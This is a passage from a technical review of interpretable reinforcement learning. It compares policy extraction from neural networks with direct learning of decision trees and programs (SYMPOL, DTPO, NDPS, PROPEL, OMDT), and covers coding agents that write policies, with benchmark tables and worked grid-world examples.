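| Version | Cart-pole | Acrobot | Lunar Lander | Mountain car | Pendulum | Normalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SYMPOL | 500 | −80 | −57 | 94 | −323 | 0.988 |
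| No weight decay | 416 | −78 | −97 | 0 | −394 | 0.865 |
| Fixed number of steps between updates | 456 | −92 | −178 | −144 | −434 | 0.598 |
| Fixed batch size | 499 | −82 | −321 | −1,819 | −434 | 0.372 |
| Same architecture for policy and critic | 136 | −196 | −277 | −552 | −1,219 | 0.080 |

The neural critic matters most. A tree of depth 7 can output at most 128 distinct values, probably too few for estimating advantages well. The version without a neural critic also used the same training settings for both trees, so poor tuning may explain some of the drop. Either way, SYMPOL needs no teacher but still depends heavily on a neural network.

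Mountain car shows how easily training can fail. A car that never pushes gets a return of 0, and a policy that hasn't yet found the goal can always improve its return by pushing less. The return of −1,819 is harder to explain, because pushes between −1 and 1 can lower the return by at most 99.9 in a run. The simulator presumably penalized pushes stronger than the engine could deliver.

The full SYMPOL method came close to neural networks on cart-pole, Acrobot and mountain car, but trailed them by almost 300 points on Lunar Lander. Extracted trees did even worse on that task, so it is unclear whether SYMPOL failed to find a good tree or no tree of this size can land well. On five grid-world tasks SYMPOL averaged between 0.939 and 0.964, and on a larger map with lava it scored 0.953 to the networks' 0.760. Observations in these worlds are categories, such as whether the square ahead contains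 lava, which suit trees that test one feature at a time.

SYMPOL also worked with A2C, an older and less stable algorithm than PPO. Its average on mountain car fell to 58, but the neural networks averaged 0 with the same algorithm. A million training steps took SYMPOL only 29 seconds on average, compared with 24 for a neural policy.

### DTPO: turning reward into labels

DTPO, short for Decision Tree Policy Optimization, never differentiates through the tree. Standard tree-fitting software works well when it has labels, so Vos and Verwer use reward to manufacture them. The first policy is a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. DTPO then repeats these steps, 1,500 times in the main experiments:

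1. Run the current tree for 10,000 steps and record the states, actions and rewards.
2. Estimate each action's advantage with the help of a neural critic.
3. For each recorded state, compute how the action probabilities should change to raise the expected return, and store the changed probabilities as that state's label.
4. Fit a new regression tree to the labelled states.
5. Keep the new tree if it improves the policy-gradient objective on the batch; otherwise keep the old one.
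6. Update the critic.

Suppose a tree gives "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each. In one state the agent went left, with an estimated advantage of 1. If the gradient step applies to each state separately with a step size of 1, the label for "left" becomes σ(1), or about 0.73. In another state the agent also went left, but the advantage was −1, so the label is about 0.27. If both states land in the same leaf, their labels average to 0.5 and the leaf's probabilities stay the same. If the pole leans left in all the states labelled 0.73 and right in all those labelled 0.27, a split on the pole's angle separates the labels perfectly, and the fitting algorithm will choose it. The tree gains a branch wherever the value of an action differs systematically between states.

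Refitting the whole tree lets DTPO reconsider every split, which earlier methods that grew a tree one node at a time could not do. But each new tree learns only from the latest batch, so it can forget any behaviour that the batch doesn't cover, whereas a neural network keeps what it has learned in its weights. Vos and Verwer therefore need 10,000 steps per update, and recommend up to 50,000 for harder tasks. They used about 15 million steps in total, compared with 10 million for their neural networks.

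DTPO does include one conversion at the end. Its leaves hold action probabilities during training, and the finished policy takes the most probable action in each leaf. DTPO partly limits the loss from this rounding by rounding a copy of the tree every ten training iterations, measuring the copy's performance, and returning the best rounded tree it has found.

Vos and Verwer limited trees to 16 leaves and tested them on 17 tasks, with three training runs each. On cart-pole, DTPO averaged 494 and a network trained with PPO averaged 493. In a game where a tiger hunts an antelope on a small grid, both won every time. On a traffic light control task, DTPO scored 26.3 and PPO's network scored −37.2. On Frozen Lake, a maze with slippery floors and a reward only at the exit, DTPO's success rate fell from 0.73 on a 4 × 4 map to 0.42 on 8 × 8 and 0.15 on 12 × 12. Random actions seldom reach a distant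 exit, and without any reward the labels carry no information. PPO's network had a success rate of only 0.01 on the largest map, so the sparse reward is a problem for policy gradients in general.

On the Pendulum task, DTPO's trees averaged −628, while extracted trees with the same 16-leaf limit averaged −207. Better trees of that size therefore exist, and DTPO's optimisation fell at least 421 points short of the best ones.

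Vos and Verwer also give a reason to prefer policy gradients to Q-learning for small trees. The goal in Q-learning is usually to value actions across the whole state space, including states that a good policy would never enter. A policy gradient improves the tree only for the states its policy visits. That focus can matter more for a tree with 16 leaves than for a network.

### Evolving and sampling formulas

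Search methods use the return to score policies, without computing a gradient through them. Genetic programming, the oldest of these methods, starts with a population of random formulas or programs. It scores each one in the environment, keeps the better ones, and makes new candidates by altering them or swapping parts between them. These random edits can make changes that no gradient could, such as replacing x with v in "a = 15x". In mountain car, that edit replaces a push that depends on the car's position with one that depends on its velocity, which builds speed on every swing.

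A score helps only if it separates better candidates from worse ones. Until some formula reaches the goal in mountain car, the formula that doesn't push at all scores best, so evolution selects for inaction. Gumin and colleagues describe tasks where an entire random population may score zero, which gives selection no basis for choosing among candidates. They also point to bloat, in which evolved programs fill up with dead code and other redundant parts. Bloat defeats much of the purpose of a symbolic policy, and limiting program size contains it but doesn't eliminate it.

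Evolving formulas takes many trials, which can be impractical on a real machine. Daniel Hein and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, therefore fit a model to records of the system's past behaviour and evolve formulas in it, scoring each by the return it earns there. They tested the method on mountain car, cart-pole and an industrial control benchmark, where it did better than evolving formulas to imitate a trained policy. Its weakness is that a search over many candidates tends to favour those that benefit from the model's errors.

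*Discovering Symbolic Policies with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Mikel Landajuela and colleagues, introduced Deep Symbolic Policy in 2021. Gumin and colleagues explain that the method uses a recurrent neural network, which samples formulas and receives a reward for how well each one controls the system. The network only produces formulas and never chooses actions in the task, so a user can discard it once the search is over.

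The approach builds on *Deep symbolic regression* (2019), which used reinforcement learning to recover formulas from data and listed control policies among its future uses. Both methods train the generator with a risk-seeking policy gradient, which aims to raise the scores of the best samples rather than the average score. This suits a search for formulas because the user needs only the best one, so most samples can be poor if a few are excellent.

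Deep Symbolic Policy becomes partly a hybrid when the action has several components. Return is a meaningful measure of a formula for one robot joint only if the other joints behave sensibly. Landajuela and colleagues start with a pre-trained neural policy. They search for a formula for one component while the network controls the rest, fix that formula, and repeat until formulas control everything. The search still scores formulas by return rather than by agreement with the network. But the early formulas must work alongside the network, so they are likely to fit its strategy, and a poor network would give the search a poor start. The claim that no teacher limits the result therefore holds fully only when the action is a single number.

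### Policies written by coding agents

In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) used a coding agent, a language model that can edit files, run programs and read the results, to write policies. Weng maintains EnvPool, a library of simulated environments, and wanted scripts that took little compute to test it without running a neural network. He asked OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, to write a policy, record its scores, inspect videos and logs of its failures, revise the code and repeat. He calls this process heuristic learning. The reward is only part of the evidence that guides the agent's revisions.

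On the Atari game Breakout, an early version of the program predicted where the ball would land and moved the paddle there. It scored 387 and then stalled because the ball was stuck in a loop where it hit no more bricks. Codex found the loop in the video and added a rule that shifts the paddle slightly after a long time without reward, which raised the score to 507. A correction for fast, low balls raised it to 839. After further adjustments for the last few bricks, the program reached 864, the highest possible score. A person can read each of these rules and see which failure it addresses.

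The agent's programs are not always so easy to interpret. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, Codex wrote a rhythmic gait with balance corrections that reached a return of 3,162. It then added a planner that, at every step, simulates dozens of small changes to the gait in a physics model and applies the first move of the best plan. The return rose to about 6,000, which Weng places in the range of common deep reinforcement learning results, though most of the networks in such comparisons have no physics model. The gait alone is a symbolic policy in the ordinary sense. With the planner added, a reader can follow how the program chooses an action but can't predict the action without running the simulation.

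Weng then ran the same procedure on 57 Atari games without human help, three times with screen images as input and three times with the console's memory. On a scale where 1 is human performance, the median score after about a million steps was 0.32 with images and 0.26 with memory, well ahead of PPO at that stage. After 9.7 million steps the medians were 0.81 and 0.59, while two versions of PPO had reached 0.88 and 0.92 at 10 million. Picking the best of the six runs for each game raises the procedure's median to 1.18, but that selects runs after seeing their scores.

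The step counts leave out the language model's computation and what it learned in training, which presumably includes a good deal about famous Atari games. These results come from a blog post, and Codex wrote the experiment reports, although Weng published the code.

On Montezuma's Revenge, a game that requires long sequences of correct moves before any reward, one run scored 400 with a fixed series of 86 manoeuvres. Weng describes the program as essentially open-loop, meaning it plays back a route and hardly reacts to the screen. The route worked because the simulator behaved exactly the same way every time. Unless the evaluation varies the conditions, a search for return is as likely to select such a program as a policy that reacts to the screen.

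### A coding agent against exhaustive search

Gumin and colleagues tested how much the language model contributes. Their benchmark has 14 games, from mowing a lawn to football, and every policy must use the same small programming language. A program can measure distances, cast a ray to find the distance to the nearest obstacle, and choose the direction that maximises an expression. Each game generates new levels from random seeds, and a policy's score is its worst result across them, so a policy that replays one fixed route is unlikely to score well.

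The simplest direct method tries every program, shortest first, but the number of programs grows quickly with depth. In a toy language with one symbol x and one function f of two arguments, there are 26 expressions of depth at most 4, 677 of depth at most 5 and 458,330 of depth at most 6. Gumin and colleagues cut the number with dozens of rules that ban redundant forms. One rule rejects "not (not A)" because it is equivalent to A. Banning a short expression also removes every longer one that contains it.

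They compared this search with Codex, now running GPT-5.5, and with a combination they call agentic sketching. In the combination, the agent writes the outline of a program with a gap in it, and the search fills the gap by trying every short expression. Each method had 20 minutes per game:

| Method | Average score, relative to search | Policies tested per game |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent alone | 0.76 | 539 |
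| Exhaustive search | 1.00 | 1.99 million |
| Agentic sketching | 1.23 | 171,000 |

Exhaustive search beat the coding agent while running on a laptop processor. In one game, a mouse collects cheese that appears when it presses a button. The search found a strategy in which the mouse circles the button until the map is full and only then starts collecting, which saves many trips. The agent did not find this strategy, and when the researchers showed it the better program, the explanations it generated were mostly that it had viewed the task too narrowly and explored too little.

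This result depends on the small language. Its only numerical constant is 2.5, so programs cannot include a tuned threshold or gain, and exhaustive search would quickly become infeasible in a richer language. Weng's agent worked in Python, where the Breakout controller relied on finely adjusted numbers. The combination did best because the agent could propose programs too long for the search to find, while the search tested many more details than the agent would have tried.

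Gumin and colleagues also trained neural policies with PPO. The networks had a higher average score than any of the program methods, mostly because of two games. In one of them, the network pressed a button much faster than the language allows. Agentic sketching scored higher than the networks in ten of the 14 games. In Dodgeball, an agent earns nothing until it picks up a ball, throws it and hits a moving target. Random button presses almost never produce that sequence, whereas many short programs in this language already refer to the ball and the target. PPO's network scored 0 in this game, and exhaustive search scored 12.

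However, the scoring favours the programs. Search ranks its candidates by their worst result, which is also the reported score, while PPO optimises the expected return. In a game about avoiding cats, PPO's network scored 595 at worst but averaged 3,031. PPO also trained for 100 million simulator steps per game, whereas exhaustive search used more than 7 billion if each of the roughly two million policies played at least one full game of 3,600 steps. Running that many steps is practical in a fast simulator, but not on a physical robot unless a learned model takes the robot's place.

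## The case for combining the two

Extraction can use up a small tree's nodes on copying network behavior that earns no reward, while direct search has little guidance when nearly all its candidates score the same. Combined methods use a network to learn from delayed reward which actions are better, which gradient-based training does well. They then select symbolic policies by the return they earn rather than by how closely they match a fixed teacher.

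Mountain car shows why both parts help. Suppose the policy class contains only formulas of the form a = kv, so only k is unknown. As with evolved formulas, a search for return favours k = 0 until some candidate reaches the goal. A trained network removes this obstacle because its actions show that the car should push in the direction it is already moving. But if the network always pushes at full strength, imitating it will produce a large k, even though a gentler push may also reach the goal and keep more of the 100 points. Once a formula reaches the goal, a search for return can correct k.

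### NDPS: searching near an imitated program

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* introduced an early method of this kind, Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS). It searches for a program that can drive a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. A person first writes a grammar, called a sketch, that limits the search to programs that switch between PID controllers depending on sensor readings. The search then has to find the switching conditions, the sensors and the numerical constants.

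NDPS trains a network and generates a pool of programs that imitate it closely. It runs these programs in the simulator and starts from the one with the highest reward. It then repeats four steps:

1. Drive a lap with the current program, label each situation with the action the network would take there, and add these examples to the record.
2. Generate programs of similar structure by turning constants into free parameters, removing some parts and growing new ones that the sketch allows.
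3. Tune the parameters, and pick the program whose actions are closest to the network's across the whole record.
4. Measure the new program's reward. If it is no higher than the old program's, stop and return the old program.

Step 1 is DAgger's remedy for compounding errors. The method uses return to choose the starting program and to decide when to stop, but it chooses every step in between by agreement with the network. It makes this compromise because reward can change erratically from one program to the next, which makes the search difficult to guide by reward.

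On the easier of two tracks, the network took 54.3 seconds per lap, NDPS's program took 61.6, and a program found by searching without the network took 127.1. On the harder track, Aalborg, the network took 109.7 seconds and NDPS's program took 158.9, while a twelve-hour search without the network found no program that could finish the race. NDPS also failed on both tracks when the researchers removed either the sketch or the examples from the program's own laps.

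These results support using a network, at least with the search methods of 2018, but they are weaker evidence for searching over program structure. Banning "if" statements raised lap times by only 0.04 seconds on the easier track and about six seconds on Aalborg, so most of the benefit came from tuning simple controllers. The tuning method also mattered. On cart-pole, NDPS reached a return of 183 out of a possible 200 when a constraint solver set the parameters, and 143 with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose which values to try next.

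### PROPEL: a teacher that stays near the program

NDPS imitates the same network throughout. If that network drives in a way that no combination of PID controllers can reproduce, the search keeps aiming at a policy outside its class. PROPEL, the method in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, changes the teacher as the program changes. It starts from a program π and repeats these steps:

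1. Add a neural correction to the program. The combined policy is h(s) = π(s) + λf(s), where f is a new network and λ, a number between 0 and 1, keeps the correction small.
2. Train f with a policy-gradient algorithm to improve the return of the sum, while the program stays fixed.
3. Project h back onto the policy class by fitting a new program to its actions, with a DAgger loop to collect the examples.
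4. Discard f and continue from the new program.

In mountain car, suppose the current program is a = 10v and training adds a 2v term that raises the return. The combined policy is then 12v, and the projection recovers a = 12v exactly. The program improves without requiring a gradient of the program itself, so the same steps work for a decision tree.

If the network learns a correction that depends on the car's position, the projection discards it because no formula of the form a = kv can express it. The next network may learn the same correction again, but PROPEL's final policy is still limited to what the policy class can express.

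Combining the two narrows the representation gap because the teacher h stays close to the class of programs. Its distance from the nearest program is at most its distance from π, the program that started the round, and that distance is the size of λf. A fixed teacher has no such limit and may have learned a completely different strategy. The disadvantage is that a small correction moves the program only a little, and in a class with few programs, the closest one to h may still be π.

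The basic algorithm also does not check whether the new program gets more reward than the old one, so a projection error in a critical state can undo the improvement the network made.

One of the programs that PROPEL found controls the accelerator in TORCS. When the car is within 0.011 of the centre line, on the position sensor's scale, the target engine speed is 0.45. Otherwise it is 0.39. The output is

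a = 3.54e + 0.03Σe + 53.39Δe,

where e is the target minus the current engine speed, Σe is the sum of recent errors and Δe is the change in e since the previous reading. Suppose the engine speed is steady at 0.40. Leaving out the small middle term, the program outputs 3.54 × 0.05, or about 0.18, near the centre line and 3.54 × (−0.01), or about −0.04, elsewhere. The car therefore speeds up only when it is well placed on the track. If the engine speed rises by 0.01 in a single step, the last term subtracts 0.53, which damps sudden surges.

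NDPS found an accelerator program with the same structure and similar constants, including target speeds of 0.44 and 0.40.

### The regret bound and its assumptions

PROPEL comes with a guarantee. Here J stands for expected cost, so lower values are better:

E[(J(π₁) + … + J(π_T))/T] − J(π*) = O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β).

The left side is the regret, the average cost of the programs from T rounds minus the cost of π*, the best program in the class. On the right, σ² bounds the variance of the gradient estimates and β bounds their bias, or average error. The projection error, bounded by ε, is the distance between the program that imitation finds and the program in the class closest to h. The O means "at most a constant times", and the constant depends on how widely the policies in the class differ and how sharply the cost can change.

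With σ = 1, β = 0 and ε = 0.01, the expression in brackets is about 0.14 after 100 rounds and never falls below 0.1. More training rounds therefore cannot make up for poor imitation, though the errors do not accumulate over rounds. The bound compares PROPEL with the best program rather than with a teacher, so it does not include the performance lost by restricting the policy class. It also applies to the average over all rounds, but PROPEL returns the last program, which may be worse than average. Testing every round's program and keeping the best would be safer.

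The proof assumes that cost is convex in the space of policies, meaning that averaging the actions of two policies in every state produces a policy that costs no more than the average of their two costs. Driving tasks can easily violate this. Suppose a car can steer either left or right around an obstacle at a cost of 10. The average of the two policies steers straight ahead and crashes, at a cost of perhaps 100, whereas convexity would allow at most 10. Without convexity, a series of small improvements can end at a program that no small change improves, even though the class contains a much better one.

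The proof also assumes that the policy class is convex, meaning that the average of two programs is also in the class. But the average of two small trees is usually a larger tree. The paper suggests choosing at random between programs, which makes the class convex but leaves the user with several programs to read. Random choice does not make the cost function convex, because PROPEL adds the network's action to the program's action instead of choosing between them.

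The theory also needs σ to be small, but in the worst case σ grows exponentially with the length of the task. Keeping the correction small reduces the variance but adds some bias. A version of the bound that counts the necessary simulator runs assumes differentiable programs and a convex imitation loss, and neither assumption holds for decision trees. The theory gives a reason to expect improvement under favourable conditions, but it does not guarantee that PROPEL will find a good racing program.

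### PROPEL's racing results

The experiments compared methods on five tracks with 25 training runs each. The network learned with DDPG, a policy-gradient algorithm for continuous actions. NDPS and VIPER imitated this network. PROPEL started either from the same kind of network or from a slow, hand-written PID controller. The table gives the median lap time in seconds, with the share of runs that crashed in brackets. An entry of "Crashed" means more than half the runs crashed.

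| Policy | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller | 313 (0%) | 323 (0%) | 244 (0%) | 340 (0%) | 403 (0%) |
| DDPG network | 79 (24%) | 90 (28%) | 101 (40%) | Crashed (68%) | Crashed (92%) |
| NDPS program | 108 (24%) | 127 (28%) | 163 (40%) | Crashed (68%) | Crashed (92%) |
| PROPEL program, from network | 98 (12%) | 108 (8%) | 140 (48%) | Crashed (68%) | Crashed (92%) |
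| PROPEL program, from hand-written controller | 94 (4%) | 119 (4%) | 147 (12%) | 125 (16%) | 257 (16%) |
| VIPER tree | 84 (24%) | 88 (28%) | 111 (40%) | Crashed (68%) | Crashed (92%) |
| PROPEL tree, from network | 78 (16%) | 85 (4%) | Crashed (56%) | Crashed (68%) | Crashed (92%) |
| PROPEL tree, from hand-written controller | 78 (4%) | 79 (4%) | 110 (16%) | 119 (24%) | 236 (36%) |

PROPEL's most striking results are on Ruudskogen and Alpine-2, where the imitation methods failed. It succeeded there only when it started from the hand-written controller, which could already finish both tracks. When it started from a network, it crashed as often as the network did. The comparison with NDPS and VIPER on these tracks therefore mostly reflects the starting policy.

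The runs that started from a network are a fairer test of PROPEL's loop. PROPEL's programs were 10% to 15% faster than NDPS's on the three easier tracks, although they crashed slightly more often on Aalborg. Its trees were slightly faster than VIPER's on two tracks and worse on the third. Repeated correction and projection therefore seem to clearly help programs, but they help trees less reliably.

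PROPEL's results depend on where it starts, which also counts against the convexity assumption. If the cost function were convex and the gradient estimates accurate, PROPEL would approach the best program from any starting point. But noisy gradients could also explain the failures, since DDPG itself often failed on these tracks.

On mountain car, PROPEL's programs averaged 95.6 and its trees 96.6, close to the network's 97.2 and far above NDPS at 67.0 and VIPER at 64.9. On pendulum, its programs averaged −188 and its trees −139, compared with −436 for NDPS and −394 for VIPER. Weak baselines may explain some of this advantage. Marton and colleagues' extracted trees averaged 97 on mountain car, well above the 64.9 for VIPER in PROPEL's experiments. PROPEL's runs also ended after 200 steps instead of the usual 999, which may have made the task harder for some policies.

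### Starting a search from an extracted program

A new projection can also build on the previous one. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) describes a search that starts from the last extracted program and tries replacing each part with every short expression that fits. It keeps the edit that best matches the teacher, then repeats the process. Twenty rounds of this search would test about as many programs as a single search one level deeper, but can build much longer programs.

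The method imitated a network that swings up a pendulum and balances it. After four rounds it found a working formula for the torque:

sin θ × cos(exp(sign(ω − 1 + e^(2 cos θ)))),

where θ is the angle from upright and ω is the angular velocity. The formula looks obscure, but the sign function outputs 1 or −1 (apart from the borderline case of 0), so the policy simply multiplies sin θ by −0.91 or by 0.93. One could write it as a single if-else rule.

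By round 56, the program had grown to 121 symbols. It resembled the network more closely but performed only slightly better. A search that optimises agreement with the network continues past the readable formula because matching each extra detail still improves its score. The paper proposes placing the search inside a loop like PROPEL's, where reinforcement learning would keep improving the teacher, but the experiments use a fixed teacher.

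### Accepting only edits that raise the return

*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses return instead of agreement to test each edit to the policy. The method first extracts an ordered list of rules from a network trained with PPO and writes it as a program in Prolog, a logic programming language. The policy follows the first rule whose conditions hold. The method then tries adding, reordering or deleting rules, and keeps a change only if the exact expected return rises by at least a fixed margin.

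The main test is a small grid world with two rooms. The agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which earns 1 point, and every step costs 0.01. One of the finished programs begins with these rules, in words:

- If a path to the goal is open, follow it.
- If you are standing on the key and still need it, pick it up.
- If there is a path to the key, follow it.
- If you are next to the door and carrying the key, open the door.
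- If you are carrying the key, walk to the door.

The grid world has 16,944 reachable states, few enough to list them all. For a given policy, one linear equation per state relates that state's value to the value of the next state, and solving these equations together gives the policy's exact return. The values 100, 99 and 98.01 in the four-cell grid solve a small system of this kind.

Because the evaluation has no sampling error, every accepted edit is a real improvement. The procedure must also stop. If the initial return is 0.60, the highest possible return is 0.812 and the margin is 0.01, it can accept at most 21 edits. The final program is only a local optimum, though, because two changes might help together when neither helps alone.

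Garrido-Merchán ran the method with well-trained networks and with networks whose training stopped early, using 15 random seeds for each. With the well-trained networks, extraction alone produced an optimal program every time, and the editing stage accepted no changes. With the undertrained networks, the extracted programs had a typical return of 0.60 and did worse than their teachers in 10 of the 15 seeds. Editing raised them above their teachers in all 15 seeds, by about 0.10 on average, with at most two accepted changes per program. The abstract describes the result as optimal in every seed, but in the detailed results one edited program stopped at 0.8108 instead of the optimal 0.8122.

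The margin of 0.10 is partly due to the networks choosing actions at random according to their learned probabilities, which wastes steps. Even when the networks were well trained, the programs extracted from them scored about 0.04 higher without any editing. The rules also depend heavily on their vocabulary. One hand-written predicate, "the direction of the shortest path to the key", performs a complete path search, so the program only has to decide where to go next. The experiments do not include an editing search that starts from an empty rule list, which would show how much the network contributed.

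The source of the proposed edits does not affect the guarantee. In a small trial, Garrido-Merchán asked the language model Claude to repair three of the weaker programs. Claude found that a rule for walking to the key did not apply next to the door, so an agent without the key could get stuck there. All four of Claude's edits passed the exact evaluation, and the three programs became optimal. The ordinary search had needed to evaluate 57 to 98 candidates for each program.

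The results on cart-pole are less favourable. Averaged over six levels of detail, the extracted rule lists scored 78.5 points lower than trees fitted with CART and 76.2 lower than trees from an adapted version of VIPER, and they scored lower than both in all 15 seeds. The finest lists, with about 120 rules, scored 480 out of 500, close to the teacher network's 490. A readable list of nine rules chose the same action as the network in about 90% of test states but scored only about 210.

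The limit of about three conditions per rule and the greedy procedure that adds one rule at a time are more likely causes of the deficit than rule lists themselves. Garrido-Merchán attributes it to rule lists because choosing thresholds the way a tree does failed to close the gap, but any decision tree can be rewritten as a rule list with one rule per leaf. The lists were also extracted without return-guided editing, so the cart-pole results are evidence about this form of extraction rather than the combined method.

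### What exact evaluation requires

Computing a return exactly requires a finite set of states and actions, the reward for each action, the probability of every possible next state, and a way to list all the states an agent can reach. The key-and-door task meets these conditions, and the editing search took less than a second per run. Cart-pole does not meet them because its state consists of four continuous numbers. Dividing each number into 100 levels would give 100 million states, and the returns would still be approximate.

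Where these conditions hold, a network may be unnecessary, because dynamic programming can compute an optimal policy directly from the known probabilities and rewards. That policy could then serve as the teacher, without the errors of an undertrained network. The key-and-door experiment cleanly demonstrates that return-guided editing can repair a flawed program, but it uses the type of task that least needs reinforcement learning.

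In larger tasks, returns must be estimated from sampled runs, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. Suppose the return varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, and an edit would raise the average by 0.01. Measuring that difference with a standard error of 0.005 takes about 3,200 independent runs of each program. Testing both programs from the same starting conditions can reduce this number. But when a search tries hundreds of edits, some will look better by luck, so the final program needs a fresh set of test runs.

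### Concessions to each route

The combined methods draw on extraction because reward alone can be a poor guide at the beginning. Without a network, NDPS's search found no program that could finish the Aalborg track, and PROPEL still relies on imitation to turn each improved policy into a program. Extraction alone may be enough when the network is good and the policy class suits the task, as it was in the key-and-door task with well-trained networks.

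Results from combining the two methods support direct learning's claim that agreement with the network is the wrong final test. PROPEL's programs drove faster than NDPS's from the same kind of starting network, and two edits made an extracted rule list outperform its teacher. In the undertrained case, the edited programs always reached the goal but agreed with their networks only about 71% of the time. That disagreement is acceptable to a user who wants a good controller, but not to one who wants an account of the network's behaviour.

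## Do the two routes end in different policies?

If extraction and direct learning use the same language and size limit, they choose from the same set of policies. Their results can then differ only because extraction selects for agreement with the teacher and direct learning selects for reward. A perfect copy of an optimal teacher is also the best policy in the set. But if the set contains no such copy, the policy that matches the teacher most closely can be very different from the one with the highest reward.

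### A perfect teacher and a failed student

The two routes can produce very different policies, as the four-cell grid world shows. The agent starts in the top-left cell, and every action in the bottom-right goal cell earns 1 and leaves the agent there. The optimal tree, "if x ≤ 1, go right; otherwise, go down", takes the agent right and then down to the goal, for a return of 98.01 with γ = 0.99.

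The action in the goal cell does not affect the return, so a teacher that goes left there is also optimal. But this teacher uses three actions on its way from the start: right in the top-left cell, down in the top-right cell and left in the goal cell. A tree with one test has two leaves, so it can represent only two of these actions.

In a run of 100 steps, this teacher spends 98 steps in the goal. A student that maximises agreement will therefore keep "left" and give up one of the other two actions. One such student is "if x ≤ 1, go right; otherwise, go left". It agrees with the teacher on 99 of the 100 steps, the maximum for a tree with two leaves. Its one mistake is in the top-right cell, where it goes left and returns to the start, so it moves back and forth between the top two cells forever and earns 0. The optimal tree agrees with the teacher on only two of the 100 steps.

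The grid has eight optimal policies, because the agent can go right or down in the top-left cell and can take any of four actions in the goal. Only two fit in a tree with one test. One is the tree above, and the other goes right if y ≤ 1 and down otherwise. All eight earn the same return, so training the teacher on reward does not favor the two that a small tree can copy. PROPEL reduces this problem by keeping its teacher close to the current program.

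### Tie-breaking and VIPER's weights

In 2026, Kohler and colleagues tested how much this arbitrary choice matters. They trained teachers on the grid 100 times with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates Q-values from experience. When several actions had the same estimated value, the teacher either took the first one in a fixed order or picked one at random. Both rules consistently produced optimal teachers. With the fixed order, however, the most common teacher went left in the goal, and DAgger and VIPER both produced the optimal tree less often than with random tie-breaking, where VIPER almost always found it.

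VIPER's weights, the gaps between the best and worst Q-values in each state, should have prevented this failure. If moving into a wall leaves the agent in place, the exact values are:

| Cell | Optimal actions | Best Q-value | Worst Q-value | VIPER's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | right, down | 98.01 | 97.03 | 0.98 |
| Top right | down | 99 | 97.03 | 1.97 |
| Bottom left | right | 99 | 97.03 | 1.97 |
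| Goal | all four | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The goal cell has a weight of zero, so VIPER would never sample it for the training set, however often the teacher visits it. A single test can perfectly separate the labels in the other cells, and the resulting tree is optimal. Exact Q-values therefore prevent the failure in VIPER, but not in DAgger, which doesn't use them.

VIPER's failures probably occurred because the teacher's Q-values were only estimates. A teacher that usually goes left in the goal cell updates its estimate for "left" more often than those for the other three actions. If the estimates are 60 for "left" and 55 for the action it has tried least, the goal cell has a weight of 5, more than twice the correct weight of any other cell. The goal cell also supplies most of the recorded states.

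Reward alone is enough to identify the right tree here, but standard reinforcement learning algorithms seldom find it when they build the tree themselves. There are only two useful tests and 16 ways to assign one of four actions to each of the two leaves, so one could score all 32 trees. Larger trees need a more efficient form of exhaustive search.

### The best tree of a given size

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) presents such a search for environments whose states, rewards and transition probabilities are known. Its method, OMDT, turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, which is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, in which some variables must be whole numbers.

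The program describes a policy by its visits. Let n(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted by γ per step. The expected return is then a simple sum, and the program maximises

Σ n(s, a) R(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the expected reward. The visits also have to be consistent with the environment. For every state s,

Σₐ n(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a) n(s′, a),

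where p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s and the last sum runs over all previous states s′ and actions a. In other words, the agent can be in a state only because it started there or moved there.

In the four-cell grid, the optimal tree makes 1 discounted visit to the top-left cell, 0.99 to the top-right cell and 98.01 to the goal, for a total of 100. Only visits to the goal earn reward. The looping tree also makes 100 discounted visits, but 50.25 are to one of the top two cells and 49.75 are to the other, so its return is zero.

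The remaining constraints force the policy to be a tree. Yes-or-no variables record which feature and threshold each test uses and which action each leaf holds, and others trace each state's path to a leaf. If that leaf holds an action other than a, n(s, a) must be zero. A solver then searches for better trees while lowering an upper bound on what any tree of that size could earn. When the best tree found earns within 0.01% of that bound, the solver has proved that the tree is optimal for its size to within that tolerance.

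Vos and Verwer used OMDT to measure how far VIPER's trees fell below the optimum. Both methods were limited to depth 3, which allows seven tests and eight leaves. VIPER's teacher was an optimal policy with exact Q-values, so errors in the teacher cannot explain the results. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best policy of any size, the seven environments that OMDT solved within two hours gave these averages:

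| Environment | States | VIPER's tree | Best tree of depth 3 | Loss from the size limit | Loss from imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation in a 3D grid | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Inventory management | 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic lights | 361 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Frozen Lake, 8 × 8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
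| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.66 |

Imitation cost almost nothing in four of the seven environments. In the other three it cost much more than the size limit did.

The large loss on XOR, unlike the failure on the grid, comes mainly from the tree-fitting algorithm. The correct action in XOR depends roughly on whether exactly one of two features is high. The agent earns 1 for each correct action and loses 1 for each mistake, so a tree that scores 1.00 must match the optimal teacher almost everywhere. The tree that best imitates the teacher is therefore also the tree that earns the most. VIPER missed this tree because its fitting algorithm, CART, picks one test at a time, and no single test on one feature separates the two actions. A better fitting algorithm should remove most of the loss without changing the imitation target.

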